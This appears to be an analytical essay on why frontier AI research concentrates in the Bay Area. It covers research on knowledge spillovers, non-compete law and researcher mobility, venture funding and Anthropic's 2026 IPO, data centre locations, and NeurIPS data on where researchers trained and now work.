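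In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe explains that the funder Coefficient Giving commissioned an extension of Moretti's study because its housing grants relied on the study. Wiebe advises readers "don't update too much on this paper". That seems right, because although inventors in larger clusters do file more patents, even after accounting for differences between the inventors themselves, Moretti's main results are no longer proof that the cluster is the cause.

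### Rochester after Kodak

Wiebe's list of ten problems with Moretti's study does not include its analysis of Kodak's decline. Kodak, the maker of camera film, employed just over half of the inventors in Rochester, New York, in 1996. Digital photography then destroyed its main business, and the number of Kodak inventors in the city fell from 1,254 in 1997 to 204 in 2007. The cause had little to do with Rochester, so the collapse is close to an experiment on what happens when a cluster shrinks.

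Moretti followed inventors who were in Rochester in 1996, wherever they later lived, excluding Kodak's own inventors and everyone else in photography. Rochester's cluster shrank by about 39% relative to other cities (the abstract's figure of 49.2% is a log change of 0.492), and the number of inventors there fell by 50.5%. The productivity of the non-Kodak inventors fell by about 19% relative to similar people elsewhere, a log change of 0.206.

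The result supports the idea that clusters matter, but it is suspiciously large. Dividing 0.206 by 0.492 gives an elasticity of about 0.42, more than six times the main estimate of 0.0662. At the main estimate, the same shrinkage would have reduced these inventors' output by only about 3%. Something else probably hurt Rochester as well. Xerox, another large local employer, was also in difficulty, although dropping its inventors hardly changed a simpler version of the comparison. Moretti asked Kodak for a list of its suppliers but did not get one, so he had to guess from industry statistics which firms had depended on it. With only one city to study, no one can separate the loss of neighbours from everything else that went wrong there in those eleven years.

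### Scientists who lost their colleagues

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Some departments lost many excellent researchers while others lost none, which let Fabian Waldinger test whether the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained published less after losing good colleagues. His 2012 paper found no fall in publications among those in the worst-hit departments, and Moretti lists it among the studies that did not find positive spillovers.

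Moretti also lists a 2010 paper by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues on the sudden deaths of eminent life scientists. After a scientist died, their co-authors published less, and the drop was about as large for those who had lived far away as for those who had lived nearby.

The scientists Waldinger studied published nearly everything they found, so a physicist in Göttingen could learn most of what a neighbour knew from journals. AI research was similarly open in 2012, but frontier labs now keep many of their methods secret.

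Gaspar and Osawa (2025), in *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography*, offer a way to think about the difference. They model two regions between which researchers can move, and define

b = knowledge spillovers from within a region ÷ all knowledge spillovers

In Gaspar and Osawa's model, researchers who learn mostly from people in their own region crowd into one region as trade between regions becomes easier. If they learn more from people in the other region, they may crowd together at first and then spread out again, because those in the smaller region can use the larger region's ideas while facing less competition to innovate. Gaspar and Osawa conclude from earlier studies that learning has become less local, as publication, the internet, migration and joint projects carry ideas further.

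Secrecy at AI labs should raise b again. But it also makes researchers more careful about what they tell friends at other labs, so the total amount of shared knowledge may shrink even if more of it stays local. Patents cannot settle this, since Moretti's data end in 2007 and OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in patent records. Job changes are more likely than dinner conversation to spread knowledge between labs, because a new employee brings years of experience that no agreement can fully erase.

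### Small gains and strong concentration

For most AI companies, the alternative to the Bay Area is another large centre, not an average American city. The table below applies Moretti's elasticity of 0.0662 to the sizes of the leading computer science clusters in 2007.

| Cluster | Share of US computer science inventors | Extra output per inventor in the Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 9.1% | 7% |
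| Seattle | 8.3% | 8% |
| Austin | 5.9% | 10% |
| Boston | 4.7% | 12% |
| Even share | 0.56% | 29% |

An advantage of 7% over New York is modest given the high cost of housing and salaries, but it could still matter because labs compete to release models a few weeks ahead of each other. If research time shrinks in proportion, a project that takes twelve months in New York would take a little over eleven in the Bay Area. The advantage may also be larger in this field than in others. Moretti's elasticity for computer science alone, estimated with fewer controls, is 0.194, which would make the gain over New York about 23%.

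Even so, nearly all of the Bay Area's share of output comes from the number of inventors there. The region had 26.1% of the inventors, and Moretti's main elasticity implies that they produced about 29% of the patents, so their higher productivity added only about three percentage points.

Even a small gain in productivity can help explain why so many researchers work in the largest cluster. If moving were free and houses cost the same everywhere, a 1% advantage would be enough to draw researchers there, and each arrival would make it slightly more attractive to the next. High rents slow this process. The process favours whichever place is already ahead, so it cannot explain how that place got ahead. Microsoft started in Albuquerque, where its main customers were, and moved to Seattle in 1979 because its founders wanted to live near their families. Seattle had few software companies at the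 time, but by 2007 it was the third-largest computer science cluster in the United States.

The other obvious explanation is that the ablest people choose the Bay Area and would do well anywhere. Moretti's data offer little support for this. When Moretti compared inventors only with themselves, the elasticity rose instead of falling, which suggests that large clusters were not attracting unusually able inventors, at least among the top tenth. AI may be different, because a few labs now choose from applicants all over the world and pay whatever it takes to get the ones they want. Such sorting could produce the concentration in notable models even without spillovers.

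### Remote work and automated research

Cheaper communication has not so far led inventors to spread out. In computer science, the share of inventors in the ten largest American clusters rose steadily from 1971 to 2007, even as email and video calls arrived. Ideas did start to travel further, however. Gaspar and Osawa review a study which found that basic internet access led inventors to cite more patents from other places.

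In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu compared the teams behind 20 million scientific articles and 4 million patents and reported that teams spread over several cities were less likely to produce breakthroughs than teams in one place. People who worked at a distance tended to share technical tasks and did less of the early thinking together. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large company and found that those who sat near their teammates received more comments on their code, although the senior engineers among them got less of their own work done.

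These reasons explain why a lab would put its own staff in one building, whether in California or Zurich, but not why rival labs would be in the same city. A company can also move knowledge between cities internally. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, a working paper summarised by Nemecek in *Recent research*, found that firms with sites in several clusters raise productivity in distant places. Google's researchers in London may therefore get some of the benefit of Mountain View without living there.

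AI systems that do research could weaken the case for living near other researchers. Someone who is stuck on a problem can now ask a model instead of a colleague, and anyone with access to the model can use it from anywhere. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could work on the 3SUM proof from the East Coast, but the model behind it was internal to Anthropic. When the best model for research in a field runs only inside one company, researchers can use it only if they work there or have the company's permission, regardless of how close they live.

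Automation would also change which people a lab needs. If AI researchers resemble the inventors in Wiebe's data, clusters help the most productive tenth and do nothing for the rest. A lab that gave routine experiments to AI agents and kept a small group of people to decide what to try would keep those who gain most from being near their peers. It might employ far fewer researchers but have more reason to keep them in San Francisco.

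## How job changes carry knowledge between companies

When a researcher moves to another lab, the new employer gains knowledge that the old one may never have written down. Economists call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through experience and cannot easily put into a manual.

Suppose an engineer spends a month finding out why a large training run keeps becoming unstable. The cause is some bad documents in the data, combined with a setting that looked harmless. The lab fixes the problem and publishes nothing. A year later the engineer joins a rival, sees a graph with the same shape and checks the data first. The rival saves most of a month, and the engineer's new colleagues learn how to diagnose the problem themselves.

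Knowledge of which experiments failed is even harder for a former employer to protect, because a new team uses it by not repeating them, and that leaves no evidence. American trade secret law lets people take their general skills to a new job, but not their old employer's secrets. Copied files do leave evidence, and employers sue when they think they can prove theft. In 2017 Google accused an engineer who had gone to Uber of taking self-driving technology, and Uber settled for $245 million.

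A region with many employers keeps more of its workers' knowledge, because people who quit can join a competitor without moving house. Each lab loses people this way, but it also hires people other labs trained.

### California's law and Boston's lost lead

In 1965 the companies along Route 128, a highway around Boston, employed about three times as many technology workers as Silicon Valley. By 1975 Silicon Valley employed about 15% more than Route 128, and over the next 15 years it created three times as many new technology jobs as Route 128. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of regional economies, attributed the shift to the regions' different habits. Californian engineers often changed employers, and annual staff turnover at Silicon Valley's electronics firms averaged over 35% during the 1970s. Boston engineers expected to rise within one large company, which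 often made its own parts instead of buying them from specialists.

In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, the law professor Gilson (1999) accepted this description but thought the habits needed explaining. Massachusetts courts enforced non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join or start a competitor for some time after they leave, but California courts did not. California's rule, which had nothing to do with technology, dates from the 1870s, when legislators were trying to combine Spanish, Mexican and English law into one legal code.

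Gilson argued that companies could not have brought about free movement of staff by choice. All of them might gain from it, but each would gain more by keeping its own people while hiring everyone else's. Early Silicon Valley employers sued employees who left, and accepted job-hopping only after the lawsuits failed. A later episode supports this account. In the late 2000s, Google, Apple, Intel, Adobe and others had secret agreements not to recruit from one another until the US Justice Department stopped them in 2010.

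California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions, such as for people who sell a company. Most other states enforce non-compete agreements of reasonable length and geographical reach, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw. An amendment in force since January 2024 wrote into the section the California Supreme Court's 2008 reading, which voids employment non-competes outside the exceptions "no matter how narrowly tailored". California's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) extended the rule to contracts signed in other states.

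The comparison with Boston is weaker evidence against non-competes than its fame suggests. Boston engineers also left to start companies. Former employees of Digital Equipment Corporation, the largest computer maker on Route 128, founded its rival Data General in 1968. Massachusetts courts often narrowed non-competes or refused to enforce them. Boston had also specialised in minicomputers, which personal computers replaced, while Silicon Valley made the microprocessors that went into personal computers. Boston has since become one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology, even though Massachusetts still enforces many non-competes.

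### Did the law change how often people moved?

*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2005) tested the argument with a US government survey. From 1994, the survey's interviewers asked people each month whether they still worked for the employer they had named the month before. The paper used answers up to 2001 from 2,972 college-educated men in the computer industry, all in metropolitan areas with technology clusters.

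In an average month, 1.95% of these men changed employers. The rate was 0.8 percentage points higher in Silicon Valley than in the other clusters, and Los Angeles and San Diego had rates similar to Silicon Valley's. Outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no more often than other Americans. This roughly fits the idea that California's law matters most in a field where companies badly want each other's staff.

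Other results fit Gilson's argument less well. Non-competes restrict moves to competitors most of all, but when Fallick and colleagues counted only moves from one computer company to another, Silicon Valley still stood out and the rest of California did not. They suggest that official industry categories may have split up the clusters in other Californian cities. They also could not show a clear difference between California and Massachusetts, because they had too few Massachusetts job changes to measure the rate there precisely.

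Michigan's repeal of its ban on non-competes was closer to an experiment. The state had banned them since 1905, but its legislature repealed the ban in March 1985 while rewriting competition law. The repeal was apparently an accident, since more than twenty pages of legislative analysis never mentioned non-competes. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in ten states they classed as not enforcing non-competes. They counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company.

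After the repeal, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to change employer, relative to inventors in the other states. The figure usually quoted from the version published in 2009 is about 8%. Michigan's rate levelled off while the rate elsewhere kept rising.

The classification of states is open to dispute. It lists Washington among the states that did not enforce non-competes, yet in 2005 Microsoft persuaded a court there to limit what Kai-Fu Lee, a speech recognition researcher, could do for Google. This matters less because the comparison depends on whether the other states' laws stayed the same, not on whether they were lenient.

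The relative fall was larger among inventors who specialised in a narrow technology. A general programmer can leave a bank for a hospital without breaking a non-compete, but nearly every employer that wants a speech recognition specialist competes with their previous employer. People who train frontier models are in the same position. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) reports that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industry after the repeal, and that those who switched earned less, probably because their old skills were worth less in the new job.

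### The labs that former OpenAI staff founded

Several groups of senior researchers have left OpenAI for new labs, and the best-known of these labs all have a base in the Bay Area.

| Lab | Year | Founders from OpenAI | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and others | San Francisco |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy | Palo Alto and Tel Aviv |
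| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Mira Murati, John Schulman and others | San Francisco |
| Periodic Labs | 2025 | Liam Fedus | Bay Area |

Anthropic's founders knew as much as anyone about training large language models. Tom Brown was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan had helped write OpenAI's study of how models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Both papers were public, so any competitor could read the results, but very few people had trained a model of that size.

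The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI largely because they disagreed with its leaders about safety and the company's direction. The disagreement doesn't explain why they chose San Francisco for their lab, but they already lived there and could hire people they knew. Safe Superintelligence was more explicit about its location. It said at its launch that its founders had deep roots in both of its cities and could recruit leading engineers there. Some former OpenAI employees went elsewhere. Jonas Schneider, for example, started Daedalus in Germany, but it is a manufacturing company and does not train frontier models.

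People can move between labs quickly. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and had joined Thinking Machines by the following February, so he worked for three labs in about six months. Thinking Machines then lost three co-founders, one to Meta in 2025 and two back to OpenAI in January 2026.

### Leaving a lab in London or China

English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used paid non-competes, lasting six months for some British staff and a year for some senior researchers. Much of the knowledge that makes a researcher valuable may become public during a year away from work. For example, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its method for training such a model four months later.

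Non-competes may also push people towards California. After Michigan began to enforce them, more of its inventors left for states that did not, and the effect was strongest among those whose work was most influential.

China's Labour Contract Law allows non-compete agreements of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who handle secrets, provided the employer pays them monthly compensation. Large Chinese technology companies use these agreements widely. Yet Beijing and Hangzhou are major sources of notable models, so a region can evidently build a strong AI industry even when the law lets employers restrict where former staff work.

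### What AI staff bring with them

Labs pay heavily for experienced people. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, cite reports that Meta offered leading researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million in 2025. They also tried to measure what ordinary companies gain by hiring AI staff, using about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. For each of 3,502 listed companies, they calculated

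AI pool = sum over source companies of (AI staff as a share of the source's workforce × the source's share of the company's AI hires)

A company that hires half its AI staff from a firm where 10% of employees work on AI, and half from a firm where 2% do, has an AI pool of 6%. Wang and colleagues tested whether companies with larger pools sold more than others with similar staff, capital and materials.

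AI knowledge spread through job changes was associated with only slightly higher sales. The elasticity was about 0.005, so doubling the pool of knowledge went with about 0.35% more sales. Earlier studies of other information technology staff had found elasticities of 0.02 to 0.03. The claim that AI spillovers are "two to three times larger" depends on adjusting for the number of workers. AI staff were about 0.2% of the workforce and information technology staff about 2%. Dividing each elasticity by the group's share of the workforce gives 2.5 for AI and 1 to 1.5 for information technology, a ratio of roughly two. Each AI worker may therefore carry more useful knowledge, but the total effect of AI hiring was at most a quarter of that found for other information technology staff.

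Wang and colleagues also conclude that the gains come mainly from hiring from companies that experiment a lot and have flat hierarchies. Their reasoning is plausible, since someone who has tested a model on real users learns what breaks, which documentation often omits. But they measure flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, and count at most 12 levels. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and four levels scores 15. Their result may therefore partly reflect the benefit of hiring from very large companies.

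Hiring of AI staff from other companies has also become more concentrated. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of companies that hired the most AI staff from others made 55.8% of these hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022.

The leading companies changed more often in AI hiring than in hiring for other kinds of work. Li and colleagues ranked companies by a measure that gives extra weight to hires from other well-connected firms. In the United States, 72.6% of companies in the top tenth for AI staff stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% for other staff. The data exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private, and end before most of the recent competition between labs.

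### Training, secrecy and places with the same law

A company that expects its staff to leave has less reason to train them, because a competitor may get the benefit. Fallick and colleagues built this cost into a model in which several companies each try a different design. One design proves best, and workers move to the company that found it. More competitors mean a better winning design, but also more job changes and less training. Adding another company raises output per worker only if

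β > (g − 1) ÷ (3g − 1)

where g is the number of companies and β is the share of the value produced in a new job that goes to the worker. Workers who keep a large share have good reason to invest in their own skills even if they expect to move. The threshold is 20% with two companies and 31% with ten, and never exceeds a third. Researchers who can command offers like Meta's probably keep far more than that, but a junior engineer might not.

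Labs can also respond by telling their staff less. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that people working on o1 at OpenAI had to check whether colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. This limits what each departing employee can take with them, but it also stops staff from learning from each other.

California's refusal to enforce most non-competes cannot explain why the cluster is in the Bay Area, because Los Angeles has the same law and a larger population. North Dakota and Oklahoma also refuse to enforce most non-competes, and neither has a comparable technology industry. Michigan's ban lasted 80 years, during which Detroit became the centre of the world's car industry and then lost ground to foreign competitors.

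Gilson warned other states against simply copying California, because weaker protection for employers also reduces their incentive to innovate. The effect of banning non-competes also depends on the number of local employers. In a country with one strong lab and no rivals nearby, a ban might mainly make it easier for that lab's researchers to leave for California.

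## Investment in California and computing elsewhere

California law makes it easier for researchers to leave one lab and start another, but a new lab also has to pay for staff and computers before it has anything to sell. In 2025, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. Companies in California received $218 billion, or 63% of the world total. The figures are based on where companies are located, but companies often spend the money elsewhere. For example, a San Francisco lab may use much of what it raises to rent computers in Texas.

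### How much California companies raise

Most of this money is venture capital, which specialist funds invest in young companies in exchange for shares. After California, the leading states were Colorado with $19 billion and New York with $13 billion. More than half of all states received less than $100 million each, though Stanford HAI warns that its state data is incomplete. Britain came third among countries, with $5.9 billion.

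The United States leads China by more in AI investment than in number of companies. In 2025 it had 23 times as much investment but only about 12 times as many newly funded AI companies (1,953 to 161).

The gap between California and the other states widened in 2026. By 20 August, California companies of all kinds had raised about $366 billion in venture capital that year, more than three times as much as the other 49 states together. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California’s Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026) took these figures from a Wall Street Journal report that used data from PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment. The previous record was $191.2 billion in 2025, about 60% of the US total, according to the trade association NVCA (2026). (That is less than Stanford HAI's figure for California's AI companies alone, because the two counts use different databases and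 include different kinds of deals.)

*Billionaire Tax Threat Hasn't Stifled Venture Capital Investment* (2026), a Los Angeles Times story carried by GovTech, puts California's share of U.S. venture capital in 2026 at "around 90%". That figure cannot be right, because it implies a national total of about $407 billion, and PitchBook (2026) had already counted $412.7 billion by the end of June. California raised a little over three times as much as all other states combined, which makes its share a little over 75%.

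### Without OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic raised $95 billion in two rounds. Removing both from California's total leaves, in billions of dollars,

366 − 122 − 95 = 149

The other 49 states together raised less than a third of $366 billion, or under $122 billion. The rest of California therefore still raised more than that, and more than five times as much as New York, which came second with $27 billion.

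California's lead over the other states combined depends on a handful of companies. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) lists first-quarter investments of $20 billion in xAI and $16 billion in Waymo, Google's driverless car company. Excluding those two as well reduces California's total to $113 billion, close to that of the other 49 states.

Press accounts say that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for half of the $366 billion, but their $217 billion is 59% of it. Part of the difference may be that investors had committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion second round before it was announced, as PitchBook notes. Leaving out that $15 billion would lower the two companies' share to 55%, but reaching half would require leaving out $34 billion. OpenAI's round doesn't explain the rest, because PitchBook's first-quarter count included it in full. The press accounts are probably using "half" loosely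 to mean "more than half".

In the second quarter of 2026, the Bay Area had 21% of American venture deals but 69% of the money invested. Without Anthropic's funding round, its share of the money would have been about 43%.

Investors also began to fund more labs abroad. *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) reports that the American share of world venture funding fell from 83% in the first quarter to about two-thirds in the second. Seven frontier labs raised at least $1 billion each in the second quarter, including DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot AI in China and Ineffable Intelligence in Britain. DeepSeek reportedly raised $7.4 billion, more than half of what all Chinese AI companies raised from private investors in 2025.

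### What the private totals leave out

Private investment totals omit most of the Chinese government's investment. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that government guidance funds, which use state money to draw private money into favoured industries, put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put $131.8 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2013 and 2025, and $757.3 billion into American ones. Adding the state money to the Chinese total would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese investment from 5.7 to 2.4. This correction is rough because the periods differ and researchers disagree about which firms count as AI firms.

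The totals also omit what large companies spend from their own profits, which is how Google funds Google DeepMind and Alibaba funds its Qwen models. DeepSeek developed its R1 model with money from a Hangzhou hedge fund run by its founder. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. Not all of that was for AI, but it was more than private investors put into AI companies worldwide that year.

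Private investment is a poor guide to how much AI research a country can do. The United States had 23 times as much private AI investment as China in 2025 but produced only 1.7 times as many notable models. Investment both attracts researchers and follows them. PitchBook's analysts expect AI investment to stay concentrated if it keeps following skilled people, who are scarce and live mainly on the West Coast.

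### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion. By comparison, private investors put about $59 billion into AI companies outside the United States in 2025. The first day's closing price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune.

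A listed company can sell shares to people who have never met its managers, without negotiating with each large investor as a private company must. A pension fund in Norway can buy shares in Anthropic as easily as a neighbour in San Francisco can. Once a lab has listed, being close to investors should matter much less. In return, the lab has to publish its accounts and explain bad results to shareholders who can sell at any time.

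A stock market listing may still strengthen the Bay Area, because it lets early employees and investors sell their shares, usually after a wait of some months. Some will use the money to start companies or back former colleagues, as early employees of PayPal and Google did. PitchBook expected the listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to be worth more than every sale or listing of an American venture-backed company since 2000. It also warned that many venture investors would receive nothing because they own no part of the three companies.

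California's venture capital total may fall sharply once its largest labs list on the stock market, even if they raise as much as before, because money raised there does not count as venture capital.

### Why early investors stay close

Investors in a new lab have little to judge except the founders. In July 2025 Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it had released a product, so investors had to judge it by Mira Murati and the other former OpenAI researchers who had joined. Investors who live nearby can ask people who have worked with the founders about them. They may also hear that a good researcher is about to leave a lab, and can offer money first.

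After investing in a company, the lead venture capitalist usually takes a seat on its board, helps it hire managers and decides whether to put in more money. For *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend surveyed 306 venture capitalists, who spent 48% of their working time on companies they had already funded. They visited each company about ten times a year on average, and more than half of the companies were within 50 miles of them. The respondents were graduates of Stanford, MIT and Dartmouth and tended to work for large firms, so they were not typical of the industry.

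### The airline-route test

Companies close to their investors might do better simply because investors can assess nearby companies more thoroughly and so choose better ones. To separate this effect from that of supervision, Bernstein and colleagues studied what happened when an airline opened a faster route between an investor and a company the investor had already funded.

From 1986 to 1994, for example, a firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, funded Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City. Until Delta introduced a direct flight in 1988, the quickest trip between the two cities involved changing planes in Chicago. If Anesta produced more patents afterwards, the cause might have been the flight or a boom in Salt Lake City. So the study compared companies like Anesta with others in the same city whose investors' journeys had not changed. It made the same kind of comparison for the investor's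 city.

In simplified form, the equation is

outcome = β × new route + controls

"New route" is 0 until a faster route opens and 1 from then on. The controls remove lasting differences between investor-company pairs, along with anything that affected either city in a given year. The number β is the effect of the new route.

The data covered 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006. In 1,131 cases a new route shortened the round trip between a company and its lead investor, by an average of 126 minutes. Afterwards the companies produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations. A company's chance of listing on the stock market in a given year rose by about one percentage point. Most of the improvement came one to two years after the route opened.

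Two further results make supervision the most likely cause. Faster routes to other investors, who supervise much less than the lead investor, had no detectable effect. Companies also did not improve before the new flights began, which they might have done if airlines had opened routes to places where business was already picking up.

The effects are too small to explain why one state raises three-quarters of the country's venture capital. Distance made investment harder but did not prevent it, since about 40% of the companies were more than 500 miles from their lead investor. The data also end before video calls became common.

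Distance seems to matter most when a company is young: the effect on patents was about 4.5 times larger for early-stage companies than for others. When a lab needs tens of billions of dollars, much of the money comes from far away. Amazon, in Seattle, and SoftBank, in Tokyo, were among the largest investors in OpenAI's 2026 round. A country that wants to keep its new labs therefore needs local investors mainly for the labs' first few years.

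PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) found that the Bay Area had secured half of the money committed to American venture funds over the previous decade. It also found that places without local capital have more trouble keeping their best companies.

### New funds in New York

Emerging managers, which are investment firms raising one of their first venture funds, may be starting to look beyond the Bay Area. In *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge*, Robbins (2026) reported in December that New York had passed the Bay Area in fund closings by emerging managers for the first time in 20 years. A fund closes when it has finished collecting money from its backers.

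This figure counts funds, and new managers' funds are usually small. PitchBook's 2025 study found that funds of at least $500 million held nearly 59% of the money American venture firms had available to invest. A fund based in New York can also invest in San Francisco. New managers may be choosing New York because established firms have taken the best deals in San Francisco, which would suggest the Bay Area is strong.

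Other cities can attract investment even when funding in California slows. American venture funding fell by 40% in the third quarter of 2026, but Bishop (2026) reports in *Rocket fuel* that Seattle-area companies raised a record $3.5 billion. Two of the three deals behind the record were for a rocket maker and a nuclear fusion company, so it is weak evidence that frontier AI research was moving to Seattle.

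### Where the computers are

Money and researchers have gathered in the Bay Area, but the largest computers that the labs use are mostly in other states.

| Lab | One of its large data centre sites |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilene, Texas |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Memphis, Tennessee |
| Meta | Richland Parish, Louisiana |
| Google DeepMind | Council Bluffs, Iowa |
| Microsoft | Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin |

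Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, which grew up around an early meeting point of internet networks. Many of the newest AI sites are in places with more spare land and power. In November 2025 Google announced that it would spend $40 billion on data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas by 2027.

A large AI campus can need a gigawatt of electricity, which is more than the city of San Francisco uses on average. Industrial customers in California pay roughly three times as much for power as those in Texas. If the difference is ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt campus running all year would cost about $876 million more to power in California. Meta's Louisiana site covers more than three square miles, and a company would struggle to find that much flat, empty land in the Bay Area at any price.

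A year's delay in getting power could easily cost a data centre developer more than a higher electricity bill would. The chips and buildings for a one-gigawatt campus cost tens of billions of dollars, and chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that two new data centres in Santa Clara, Nvidia's home city, were empty because the local utility could not yet supply them.

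Researchers can use distant machines with little inconvenience, because a signal from San Francisco reaches Texas in a few hundredths of a second. Being close to users matters more for data centres that handle their questions, but these don't need to be near the researchers either.

The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This figure counts a small server hall the same as a gigawatt campus, so it is a weak measure of AI capacity. Electricity is probably less of an obstacle in China than in the United States, since The Next Web reports that China's reserve of generating capacity has never fallen below 80%.

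### Computers without researchers

Several countries now have large computing projects but few frontier researchers. In May 2025, for example, Amazon's cloud business and the Saudi company Humain announced a $5 billion plan for AI infrastructure. These projects bring the host country construction work, some tax revenue and a fairly small number of permanent jobs. If a Californian lab rents the machines, most of the knowledge gained from a training run stays with its researchers in California.

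Texas, Tennessee and Indiana have AI computing sites, but none of the 20 organisations with the most notable models in 2025 had its headquarters in those states. This is weak evidence that computing sites do not attract AI developers, because many of the sites are new. American researchers can also use the computers in Abilene, Texas, from home, so they have no reason to move there.

A foreign government could get more from a data centre than Texas has by reserving part of it for local universities and companies. That would help researchers already in the country who might otherwise leave to find more computing power, but it would do much less for a country with hardly any such researchers.

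A country with researchers and money but few computers is in a better position than one that lacks researchers, because it can sign a rental contract for computers within weeks, while training a researcher takes years. Anthropic became a frontier lab using computers owned by Amazon and Google. Renting from abroad carries a risk, since the owner's government can cut off access. US export controls on advanced chips and remote computing already do this to some Chinese companies.

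## Where top AI researchers train and work, and how governments compete for them

A country that is short of AI researchers can train more, keep the ones it trains or recruit from abroad. The United States depends heavily on recruitment. About two thirds of the leading AI researchers working there earned their first degree in another country. China trains more leading AI researchers than the rest of the world combined. It used to lose most of them, mainly to the United States, but now keeps more than two thirds.

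### Tracing the authors at one conference

The best evidence on where top AI researchers train and work comes from studies of authors at NeurIPS, a yearly machine learning conference that rejects most of the papers it receives. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, traced authors from the 2019 and 2022 conferences. After it closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China took over the project. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026, traces just over 10,000 of the 2025 conference's 25,677 authors.

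The study defines a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree. Kaiming He, who led the ResNet work in Beijing, studied at Tsinghua University and is now a professor at MIT, so by this rule he counts as a Chinese researcher working in the United States. Fei-Fei Li, who started ImageNet, grew up in China but took her first degree at Princeton, so she would count as American.

The table adds 2019 figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). "Working" includes graduate study.

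| Share of traced authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Retention rate for China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The retention rate is the share of researchers with a first degree from a country or region who now work there. In 2025 it was 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe.

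### Where each country's researchers come from

Multiplying a country's share of first degrees by its retention rate gives the share of all traced authors who both trained and work there:

China: 57% × 69% = 39%

United States: 13% × 89% = 12%

China employs 41% of the authors, and nearly all of them trained there. Of the roughly 4,200 traced authors in China, only about 60 to 200 took their first degree elsewhere, allowing for rounding. The United States employs 34% of the authors, and about two-thirds of them took their first degree abroad.

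KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a finding that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the share has since risen four points, which would make it about 42%. Only about 34% of the researchers in America have an American first degree, so the Chinese-trained group is now larger.

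China's share of the authors rose about 13 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. If its retention rate had stayed at 57%, the share would have risen about six points, so roughly half the gain came from training more researchers and half from keeping more of them.

Few of the researchers China kept had come back from jobs in America. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. China's retention rate therefore seems to have risen mainly because new graduates stayed. A few returnees can still matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and later founded Moonshot AI in Beijing.

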